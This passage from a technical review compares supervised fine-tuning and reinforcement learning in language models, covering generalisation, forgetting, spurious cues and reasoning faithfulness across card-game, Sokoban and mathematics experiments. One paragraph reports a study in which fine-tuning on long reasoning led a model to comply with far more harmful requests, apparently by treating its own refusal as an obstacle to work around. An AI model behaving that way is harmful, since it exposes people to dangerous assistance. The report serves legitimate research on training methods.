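The comparison gave SFT and RL the same amount of computation but not the same amount of data. About two-thirds of the RL computation in the card game went into generating attempts, according to Chu and colleagues' compute formula. With the same computation, the SFT copy could train on roughly three times as many tokens, all from examples with the same rule in the prompt.

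The RL copy also practised correcting itself, and the tests counted a hand as solved if any of the model's attempts succeeded. This practice seems to have mattered, since accuracy under the new card values rose by 6.0 points when RL allowed ten attempts per hand but by only 0.5 points when it allowed one. To see whether SFT suffered from a lack of such data, the researchers also ran SFT on transcripts that included errors and the program's feedback, but accuracy under the new values still fell.

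In the image tasks, the reward depended on card recognition as well as the final outcome. A correct equation earned 5 points, and misreading the cards lost 1.5. RL improved the model's recognition of cards and SFT worsened it, but the penalty directly trained the RL model to recognise them. SFT did not put extra weight on the few tokens that name the cards, and Chu and colleagues suspect that it mostly fitted the more numerous reasoning tokens instead.

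Suit colour is a clean example of a spurious feature, because it has no bearing on a card's number. But the test with red cards is hard to interpret, because SFT also did badly on the black cards it had trained on. Ten more SFT runs with different settings never rose steadily above a 30% success rate. A drop on red cards could therefore reflect worse card reading in general. Showing both copies the same hands in black and in red would have given a reliance gap for colour.

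### The effect of a prompt that never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT fails because the instructions in its training prompts never vary. If "up" always means up and a king is always worth 10, the model can ignore those instructions and still answer correctly in training. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

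The best test used a prompt that didn't match the scoring. The prompt told the model to use numbers for the four moves, but the program accepted only the old words, so a model should succeed only if it ignored the instructions and followed the training rule. After SFT on answers alone, Llama succeeded in 90% of these puzzles and in none of those where the program required numbers. Since it could still solve the puzzles, its failure when numbers were required was not due to a loss of skill. In the card game, it succeeded on 68% of hands when the scoring followed the old values and the prompt gave new ones.

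They then varied the prompts. In Sokoban, they used four random words for the moves in each training example and explained what the words meant. In the card game, they changed the values of the face cards from example to example. The table gives Llama's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, usual words | Sokoban, numbers for moves | Sokoban, mismatched scoring | Cards, faces worth 10 | Cards, faces worth 7 | Cards, faces worth 11 to 13 |
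|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 92% | 0% | 90% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 91% | 0% | 82% | 72% | 6% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 99% | 43% | 32% | 96% | 93% | 86% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 99% | 95% | 0% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 43% | 28% | 0% | 92% | 83% | 76% |

Varied prompts removed the reliance on the old words without any reward, by breaking the correlation in the demonstrations. The same remedy worked for viewpoints in Xing and colleagues' robot experiments.

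The last column, however, shows Chu and colleagues' own test, where varied prompts alone barely helped. This is probably because face values of 11 to 13 require arithmetic with numbers that were absent from training. When Lin and colleagues kept the rule the same and added cards worth 14 to 19, answer-only SFT also solved just 2% of hands, or 4% with varied prompts. Much of the failure on the original card test may therefore not be due to a memorised rule.

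Training on worked reasoning fixed most of that, but the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B models that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. The comparison also favors SFT because there was no RL run with varied prompts. In Sokoban, RL worked poorly with Llama even on the training task, so SFT's advantage there is weak evidence. Qwen allows a fairer comparison. RL scored 90% with the usual words and 69% with numbers, while SFT on answers with varied prompts scored 91% and 89%. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average over these tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

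In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving the model's weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success on Sokoban with numbers rose from 0% to 62%, and its success under mismatched scoring fell from 83% to 0%. Its success with the usual words also fell, from 92% to 77%. Limiting how far training moves the model can therefore prevent much of the reliance. This may help explain why RL produces less of it, since RL-trained models tend to stay closer to their starting point than SFT-trained ones. In the card game, though, the same penalty reduced success under the training rule from 71% to 15%, so it prevented most learning.

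### Stopping too early and copying poor solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether SFT on mathematics helps with other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 problems with long worked reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only responses with correct answers. A full run took 640 steps and went through the data eight times. The table shows averages over three runs.

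| Test | Before SFT | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one pass through the training data, the model had improved a lot in mathematics and slightly in science and programming, but had become worse at following instructions. This resembles the usual finding about SFT, but here most of the weakness disappeared with more training.

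The early dip looks like imitation of an incidental feature. The demonstrations were long because they included exploring and checking ideas, and the model learned their length first. Its average response to a programming problem grew from about 800 tokens to more than 21,000 by step 40, then shrank to under 13,000 as accuracy improved. The smallest Qwen3 model that Ren and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, stayed long-winded and ended slightly worse at mathematics than it began. In one example, it repeated the same check dozens of times without reaching a conclusion. Ren and colleagues did not vary length independently of content, so this is an interpretation of the training curves, not a measured reliance gap.

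The quality of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. On the same problems, SFT on short human solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score to 20.4% and its mathematics score slightly, to 74.8%. Training on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised the mathematics score to 91.5%, although the game involves almost no mathematical knowledge.

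SFT on the long reasoning also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. It gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of them before SFT, 53.7% after SFT on the full reasoning, and 23.3% after SFT on the same problems and solutions with the exploratory thinking removed. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as one.

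Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates. SFT did much better on a set of competition problems (66.0% compared with at most 19.7%) and on programming (55.1% compared with 44.0%), while results on following instructions were mixed. But the SFT model learned from a stronger teacher, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, partly because they did not match total computation.

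### Matching the number of attempts

RL usually generates several attempts per question, while SFT often trains on one answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SFT with as many attempts per question as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions. RL with GRPO, using eight attempts per question, raised the average score on twelve tests outside the mathematics benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

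The SFT demonstrations came from the finished RL model and from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The data started with one correct answer per question and grew to about 138,000 attempts in total, the number RL had used.

| Source of demonstrations | One correct answer per question | About 138,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

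SFT matched RL when given enough attempts from the RL-trained model. The mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but it is safer to conclude that it was as good as RL than that it was better. The lead is small next to standard errors of about 0.4 on each score, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it led RL by only 0.1 points.

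More attempts helped much less when they came from the stronger model. Changing the source made a difference of 7.0 points at the larger size and 3.8 points at the smaller one. The improvement therefore can't be split into separate contributions from volume and source, because most of the benefit of volume depended on the source.

About 71% of the 138,000 attempts ended in a wrong answer. SFT on only the 39,600 correct attempts already came close to RL, and adding the wrong ones improved its average score on other subjects. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts contain useful intermediate steps.

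The model may instead have been learning how to present its answers. Nearly three-quarters of RL's initial lead over SFT on the RL model's answers came from two related multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, SFT on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many responses. Without these two tests, RL averages 44.7, SFT on one answer per question from the RL-trained model averages 43.2, and SFT on a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B averages 44.5. Much of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore have been due to answer format.

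### More attempts, or more ways to solve a problem?

Hou and colleagues tested whether the larger data set helped only because it involved more training. When they repeated a smaller set of attempts, keeping computation roughly fixed, scores on other subjects fell. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 with the same number of updates. But the experiments differ in an important way, because each question in Hou and colleagues' full data set already appeared eight times with different attempts, so the model got both repetition and variety.

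Their explanation is that larger data sets contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as symmetry arguments or generating functions. When the researchers removed the rarest methods from the demonstrations, the trained model's correct responses on MMLU-Pro used rare methods 40 times instead of 108. This supports the first half of the explanation, that models use more of the methods they have seen. The counts don't measure how many of those questions the model would have solved another way.

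They also analyse a one-layer model in which each question has $K$ correct answers and each answer has its own clue in the prompt. Training prompts contain several clues together, but each test prompt contains only one, so the model must have learned that clue. If nearly all demonstrations use the most common answer, SFT learns to attend to its clue and neglects the others. The theorem guarantees that SFT succeeds on clues whose answers make up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations for that question, and fails at least half the time on clues whose answers make up at most $1/K$. For $K=100$, those shares are about 22% and 1%, although the theorem strictly applies only to large $K$.

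RL in this model learns all the clues equally well because every correct answer earns the same reward and the proof assumes no initial preference between clues. A policy starts with a strong preference if it has already imitated demonstrations that favor some clues. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy would then keep the probabilities of equally rewarded answers in their starting ratio. The theorem therefore compares RL with imitation and doesn't show that RL after imitation would teach the model the clues it had neglected.

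### Changing the weights on the demonstrations

Another way to find the cause of the gap is to change one part of SFT's objective and leave everything else alone. Wu and colleagues do this with reward-rectified SFT, introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*. It starts from the fact that the SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ can be written as an RL gradient:

$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

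The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero unless the policy reproduces the demonstration exactly, in which case it is one divided by the probability the policy gave that demonstration. A demonstration with a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 100, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets 2. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards whatever the model considers least likely, including accidents of wording.

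The correction multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives that token, which cancels the denominator. With two possible actions, this changes the gradient towards the demonstrated action from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, which is the gradient for RL in the earlier comparison with imitation. The method uses no attempts by the model and no checker, so any improvement must come from the weighting. Lin and colleagues report that it generalises better than ordinary SFT.

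The weighting therefore seems to be part of the cause, but how much is unclear. According to Ren and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used demonstrations of uneven quality, and ignoring surprising tokens should help most when demonstrations are poor. Like RL, the correction pushes only weakly against a spurious cue that the model already follows almost every time. The corrected objective would protect a model against learning to rely on new spurious cues but make existing reliance much slower to unlearn.

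### Which tests isolate a spurious feature?

These studies use the word "generalization" for quite different things, and only some of their tests are informative about spurious features.

| Test | What changes | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed Sokoban moves, face cards worth 5 or 7 | The rule in the prompt | Reliance on the training rule, which mismatched scoring can confirm |
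| Compass words to "left" and "right" | The list of actions and the way of describing turns | Mainly reliance on the training rule |
| Black cards to red | Suit colour | Reliance on colour, or poor card reading in general |
| Face cards worth 11 to 13 | The rule and the size of the numbers | Reliance on the rule, or weak arithmetic |
| New cities | Streets, landmarks and routes | Weak transfer to new places |
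| Other school and university subjects | Nearly everything | Missing knowledge, forgetting or an unfamiliar answer format |

Only the last row provides evidence that SFT can do as well as RL on other subjects. It doesn't show that the two methods rely on the same features, because models that rely on different features can have equal scores.

### How much is left for the algorithm?

Whether a model learns the fixed rule depends more on the variety of its training prompts than on the choice of algorithm. Varied prompts raised SFT's score on renamed moves from 0% to about 90%, and the RL reward in Chu and colleagues' experiment did not encourage following a new rule. But when the prompts are narrow, models do seem to learn the fixed rule less from RL than from SFT on bare answers. A plausible reason is that RL keeps the model closer to its starting point, since a penalty on weight changes had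 a similar effect in Sokoban.

Hou and colleagues' result implies that the update rule itself has almost no effect on transfer to other subjects once SFT has the right data. SFT still depended on RL, which produced the model that wrote the successful demonstrations. SFT on an equally large set from the stronger model scored 7.1 points below RL. The RL-trained model's demonstrations may work better because they resemble the original model's own attempts, or because RL improved those attempts. To separate these explanations, researchers could train on 138,000 attempts sampled from the original model before any RL. If SFT still matched RL, the advantage would come from the source of the text, and engineers could obtain it without optimising a reward.

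## How the order and amount of imitation change the result

RL starts from the policy that imitation produced and usually changes it less than further imitation would. What the policy learned during imitation, and how firmly, can therefore determine which features it finally relies on.

### Why RL stays close to its starting point

Many different policies can solve the same task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy RL tends to find the one closest to its starting policy in KL divergence. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. If we sample outputs from the starting policy $\pi_0$ and keep only the correct ones, they follow the distribution

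$$\pi^{\dagger}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y)=1]}{\Pr_{\pi_0}(r=1\mid x)}.$$

This distribution has the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of all distributions that are always correct, equal to $-\log\Pr_{\pi_0}(r=1\mid x)$. Each step of RL moves the policy slightly toward it, because RL samples the policy's own outputs and makes the correct ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL ends at the closest always-correct policy the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. Their proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which is not generally true of neural networks.

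One experiment tested the idea on a small network that sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network assigns 50% probability to "4", 15% to "6", 5% to "8" and 30% to "7". The closest correct policy drops "7" and keeps the other three in proportion, at 71%, 21% and 7%, with a divergence of 0.36. Imitating a demonstrator who always answers "8" would also give perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 3.0.

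The network first learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained on digits alone, so the researchers could measure how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence from the starting policy, measured on digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and SFT, while changes in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%. The 96% figure is for the divergence in the opposite direction to the one in the proof. The proof's direction accounted for 93%. When the demonstrations followed the correct policy closest to the starting one, SFT forgot even less than RL. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT can match RL when it trains on the right data.

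Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success only and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task and left the older scores nearly unchanged. SFT also improved performance on the new task but substantially lowered the older scores, with the largest losses in mathematics. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, a weaker link than for digits but still a clear one.

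The robot experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. With RL, the model largely kept its skill with drawers, while with SFT it lost more of that skill as it got better at picking up the can. None of these tests measured reliance on a spurious feature.

### On-policy data or the KL penalty?

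To test whether the usual KL penalty is what keeps a model near its starting point during RL, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran GRPO with and without the penalty on Llama and Qwen models. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

They also compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows changes in percentage points. The other tasks include mathematics and two safety tests.

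| Model and training task | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, trained task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic game | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
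| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic game | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Two research teams attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to GRPO's comparison of each attempt with its group. In one team's experiments, REINFORCE, an older algorithm without that comparison, learned less than GRPO but forgot little in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama trained on instructions, which lost 7.7 points. In a separate test, Shenfeld and colleagues found that an on-policy method that trained only on correct attempts behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

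Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by divergence from the starting policy, but Chen and colleagues report that the link doesn't always hold in their experiments. One of their results seems to be an exception. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. By Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, those answers are samples from the closest always-correct policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. Instead, it caused much more forgetting than RL did for a similar gain.

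One possible explanation is that SFT moves the model past the distribution its demonstrations came from. With a limited number of answers and a high learning rate, the model can fit the particular wording of those answers. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even with more passes through the data. In tests with two Qwen models, SFT on new answers generated at the start of each pass matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. The data apparently has to be updated as the policy changes, but not at every step.

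Research on image models supports the same conclusion. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports that Qwen2.5-VL models learned to solve jigsaw puzzles faster with SFT than with RL, but they forgot earlier skills with SFT and kept them with RL.

### Good and bad habits both survive

Staying close to the starting policy protects skills, but it protects harmless spurious habits too. Let $q_0$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that show some habit, such as a pointless web search. Let $a$ be the accuracy of outputs with the habit and $b$ the accuracy of those without it. In the closest always-correct policy, the habit's share is

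$$q^{\dagger}=\frac{q_0\,a}{q_0\,a+(1-q_0)\,b}.$$

This is the limit of the exponential formula from the analysis of rewards as the KL penalty goes to zero. If the habit starts at 30% and the model is correct 40% of the time without it, the result depends on how often the model is correct with it.

| Accuracy with the habit | Habit before RL | Habit after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% |
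| 60% | 30% | 39% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where the habit halves the model's chance of success but still appears in 18% of the final policy's outputs. The habit can survive because RL only has to remove wrong answers, and some outputs with the habit were right.

A cue that is always right in training also survives, because the cloned policy that follows it is already optimal. SFT on new demonstrations would change that policy more, which could help or hurt. It could help if the new demonstrations contain no misleading correlation, because SFT tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

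### How out-of-distribution accuracy rises and falls during SFT

Chu and colleagues compared RL with further SFT from a single starting model. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game but tested each model throughout SFT and started RL from many checkpoints. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B under the original card values and tested them under the new ones.

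During SFT, accuracy under the new values rose early and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. The peak came at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and checkpoint 120 of 800 for Qwen. Running RL from the final SFT checkpoint raised Llama's accuracy under the new values, as in Chu and colleagues' experiment, but never above the early peak.

| Starting point for RL (Llama) | Effect on accuracy under the new card values |
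|---|---|
| Before about checkpoint 420 | RL does not restore it |
| Checkpoints 420 to 1,200 | RL restores some of what SFT lost |
| After about checkpoint 1,200 | RL no longer restores it |

Jin and colleagues suspect that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures. In the middle range, the SFT model solved about 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. The earlier gradient analysis gives this idea some support. The RL signal, $p(1-p)$ for a choice between two actions, is 0.24 at a success rate of 40% and 0.16 at 80%, but only 0.05 at 95%. When Jin and colleagues skipped SFT or stopped it very early, RL sometimes raised the reward without making the model better at solving hands.

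The claim that RL only restores what SFT lost is less secure than the finding that test scores rise and then fall during SFT. At its best checkpoint, Llama solved 41 of the 234 test hands (17.5%). It solved 40 at checkpoint 100 and 35 at checkpoint 150, so chance could easily have moved the peak. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by test score also makes the peak look too high, and the RL score was not selected this way. Engineers could not find the peak from the training loss or from the loss on new hands under the old rule, since both kept falling. Jin and colleagues therefore compare RL to an automatic form of early stopping.

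### Does RL remove reliance on the old card values?

As in Chu and colleagues' experiment, the reward did not encourage the model to read the new values. RL also started from a model that had already lost accuracy, so staying close to that starting policy can't explain the improvement. Some other change must have carried over to the test.

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that when a hand has several solutions, RL rewards all of them, whereas SFT penalises any that differ from the demonstration. A model has to search many combinations for a solution. With the hand 4, 5, 7 and 10, for example, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 is a solution but 7 × (10 − 5) − 4 isn't. Better search would help under any card values, even if the model misread the king just as often as before.

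The model had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the new card values then rose until the peak. But over the period before the peak, the probability it gave to correct answers under those values fell, with the loss rising from 0.43 at checkpoint 30 to 0.77 at checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues think the model was misreading the face cards more often while getting better at arithmetic whenever it read them correctly. If so, its reliance on the old rule was already growing while its out-of-distribution accuracy improved.

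The recorded errors don't clearly confirm this. The share of attempts marked as using invalid numbers was 4.3% at checkpoint 50 and 3.8% at checkpoint 140, but about 90% of attempts fell into the broader "no solution" category, which could include many misread cards. Running Lin and colleagues' test with mismatched scoring at each checkpoint would settle the matter, because success on it should fall if RL reduced reliance on the old rule.

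### Directions in the weights

Jin and colleagues also looked for the source of these changes in the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the matrix's input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the factors by which the matrix scales each one. The researchers restored either the singular values or the directions in the final SFT model to those from its best out-of-distribution checkpoint.

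Restoring the directions had large effects, while restoring the singular values made almost no difference. In Llama, restoring the 768 strongest directions, or the 1,024 weakest, recovered accuracy under the new card values, but restoring the strongest 2,560 greatly reduced accuracy under the training rule. Qwen was less sensitive. Undoing RL's changes to the directions also tended to make Llama worse, so imitation and RL both appear to work by rotating directions in the weights.

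This finding explains less than it may seem to, because restoring all the directions almost restores the old model. The singular values changed by at most about 0.005, so nearly all of the difference between the two checkpoints had to be in the directions. The tests of which directions matter are more informative, but they don't identify a direction that represents "the king is worth 10". The angles between the starting and final directions looked nearly identical for SFT and for SFT plus RL, and Jin and colleagues say the mechanism remains unresolved.

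They put the result to practical use by penalising rotation of the 512 strongest directions during SFT. This kept out-of-distribution accuracy above that of ordinary SFT at nearly every checkpoint, with similar accuracy under the training rule. Lin and colleagues' penalty on weight changes worked similarly in Sokoban, though it hindered learning more.

### How much SFT is too much?

The best time to stop SFT varies widely between models and tasks. In another of Jin and colleagues' experiments, models learned to compute the rank of a matrix and then had to compute a determinant. Accuracy on determinants peaked at checkpoint 50 for Llama and 650 for Qwen.

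Other studies disagree on how much long SFT harms later RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra passes through the demonstrations steadily improved scores after SFT but reduced the gains from later RL. The model with the best SFT score was usually not the best after RL. Rising loss on held-out examples predicted this problem better than the SFT score did.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports more favourable results. RL started from four SFT checkpoints and generalised better with more SFT, up to 3,000 steps. At 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorised its training data, but this neither helped nor harmed the later RL. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that running SFT until performance levelled off gave the best starting point for out-of-distribution reasoning. Only severe overfitting,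 on a large set of easy problems, left the model unable to improve through RL.

These results are compatible if the amount of SFT matters mainly because it changes how varied the policy's attempts are. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that the diversity of a model's responses after SFT predicts its performance after RL better than its accuracy after SFT does. Two models can be equally accurate even though one tries several approaches and the other always repeats the same one, and the first gives RL more approaches to reinforce.

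For a spurious cue, the variety that matters is how often the policy goes against the cue. If the imitation data always pairs the cue with the right action, more imitation keeps raising the probability that the policy follows the cue, even after accuracy has stopped improving. The table shows how this would affect GRPO with eight attempts per prompt, on prompts where the cue is wrong.

| Probability of following the cue | Groups with at least one attempt that goes against it |
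|---|---|
| 88% | 64% |
| 98% | 15% |
| 99.8% | 2% |

All three policies would score 100% on held-out demonstrations if they always chose their most likely action, but RL would find a correction far more often starting from the first policy than from the last. Too much imitation can therefore leave a policy relying on a spurious feature even when the reward clearly penalises it. Chu and colleagues' over-trained checkpoint may have had this problem as well as an uninformative reward.

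### A few expert examples can change what RL teaches

A short imitation stage can also lead RL to a better solution. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes first. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a verifiable reward that checked only the final answer.

Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the written reasoning short at every possible point and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

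$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\left(p_k,\,p_T\right),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when they are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, can't exceed 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.9 after that. The score is then 0.40. If the probability starts at 0.8 instead, the score is only 0.01, because the model had almost settled on its answer before it began to reason.

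RL without prior SFT on reasoning lowered this score in 19 of 40 puzzle-like tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and hard for another model to follow, RL worked about equally well when the model answered without reasoning.

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which the score had ended near zero, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. The second measure in the table, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which a separate model, given the reasoning, reaches the same answer with or without the question.

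| Expert explanations before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and generally ended higher with more of them, reaching roughly 50% to 63% in the larger settings. Shenfeld and colleagues' principle suggests a reason. Without the explanations, the easiest way to improve on the starting policy may have been to guess the answer better. Imitation made useful reasoning more likely, so policies that relied on such reasoning were closer to the starting policy, and RL could strengthen them.

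The experiment covers only tasks where RL alone had produced reasoning with little effect on the answers, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Adding the causal importance score to the reward, instead of imitating expert explanations, also made answers depend more on the reasoning, with similar accuracy.

These scores are only indirect evidence about spurious features. A model that had learned to read the answer from a question number, as in one of the planted-cue experiments, would have the answer before it wrote any reasoning, so it would probably score low. But so would a model that solved an easy problem correctly in a single step. A model that relies on a shortcut can also score high, because its written reasoning may follow the cue. For example, it could write "the reference tag means I should search" and then act on that sentence. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need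 to add or remove the cue and measure how the reasoning and the answer change.

### Each stage can undo the other

Niu, Bai, Han and Zhang (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that the two stages can't be treated as independent. A simple version of this point follows from the two objectives. Suppose SFT reaches its optimum, so that the policy $\pi_0$ matches the demonstrator exactly, and RL with a KL penalty then reaches its own optimum $\pi^*$. On the same prompts, the imitation loss has risen by

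$$L(\pi^*)-L(\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

If SFT on the original demonstrations then takes the policy back to $\pi_0$, the penalised reward falls by

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

RL after imitation raises the imitation loss, and returning to the demonstrations then lowers the penalised reward, unless the reward gave no reason to change the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, RL with $\beta=0.25$ reduced a harmful habit from 30% to about 5% and raised the imitation loss by 0.30. Returning to the demonstrations restored the habit to 30% and lowered the penalised reward by 0.075.

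A higher imitation loss after RL therefore doesn't necessarily mean RL damaged the model. Here the loss rises because RL removed a behavior of the demonstrator's that the engineers didn't want. Removing a useful skill could also raise it, so the imitation loss alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

The order of the stages matters a lot in this idealised case because the policy ends at the optimum of whichever stage comes last. If SFT comes last and its demonstrations contain a spurious correlation, the policy will learn it again. Real training usually stops well before either optimum, so traces of the first stage can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. Engineers who need SFT after RL could reduce the risk by using the RL-trained model's own successful answers as demonstrations, since these would already lack much of the behaviour that RL had discouraged.

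### Training with both objectives at once

Several methods combine the imitation and RL objectives, which removes the need to choose an order. Jin and colleagues describe two for language models. UFT adds supervision from demonstrations to the RL objective and trains in a single stage. Prefix-RFT starts each attempt with part of a demonstration, lets the model finish it, and applies RL to the part the model wrote.

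A simple calculation shows how a combined loss treats a copied habit. Suppose demonstrations show the habit at a rate $h$, the habit lowers the reward by $d$, and the imitation loss has weight $\lambda$. If training can set the habit's final rate $q$ freely, the best value satisfies

$$\lambda\left(\frac{h}{q}-\frac{1-h}{1-q}\right)=d.$$

With $h=0.3$ and $d=0.5$, we can compare this with ordinary RL that starts from a policy with the habit at 30% and uses a KL penalty of the same weight.

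| Weight ($\lambda$ or $\beta$) | Habit with a KL penalty | Habit with a combined imitation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.04 | almost 0% | 2% |

The combined loss preserves more of the habit than a KL penalty does because cross-entropy becomes very large when the policy gives a low probability to something the demonstrator did. As the weight $\lambda$ shrinks, the habit declines only in proportion to it under the combined loss, roughly as $\lambda h/d$, but exponentially under a KL penalty. A habit that doesn't affect the reward stays at 30% under both.

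Starting the model from part of a demonstration can bring it close enough to a solution for some attempts to succeed, which gives RL a signal that it might otherwise lack. But if that part contains the spurious habit, such as an unnecessary search at the start, the model never tries the task without it. Varying the length of the part, and sometimes leaving it out, would give RL attempts in which it could correct the habit.

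These calculations concern outputs on the training prompts, so they don't predict out-of-distribution accuracy. The closest evidence comes from driving, where RAD had fewer collisions when trained with both imitation and RL than with either alone. For mathematics, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* favours SFT followed by RL over the other arrangements it compared.

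### Following one cue through both stages

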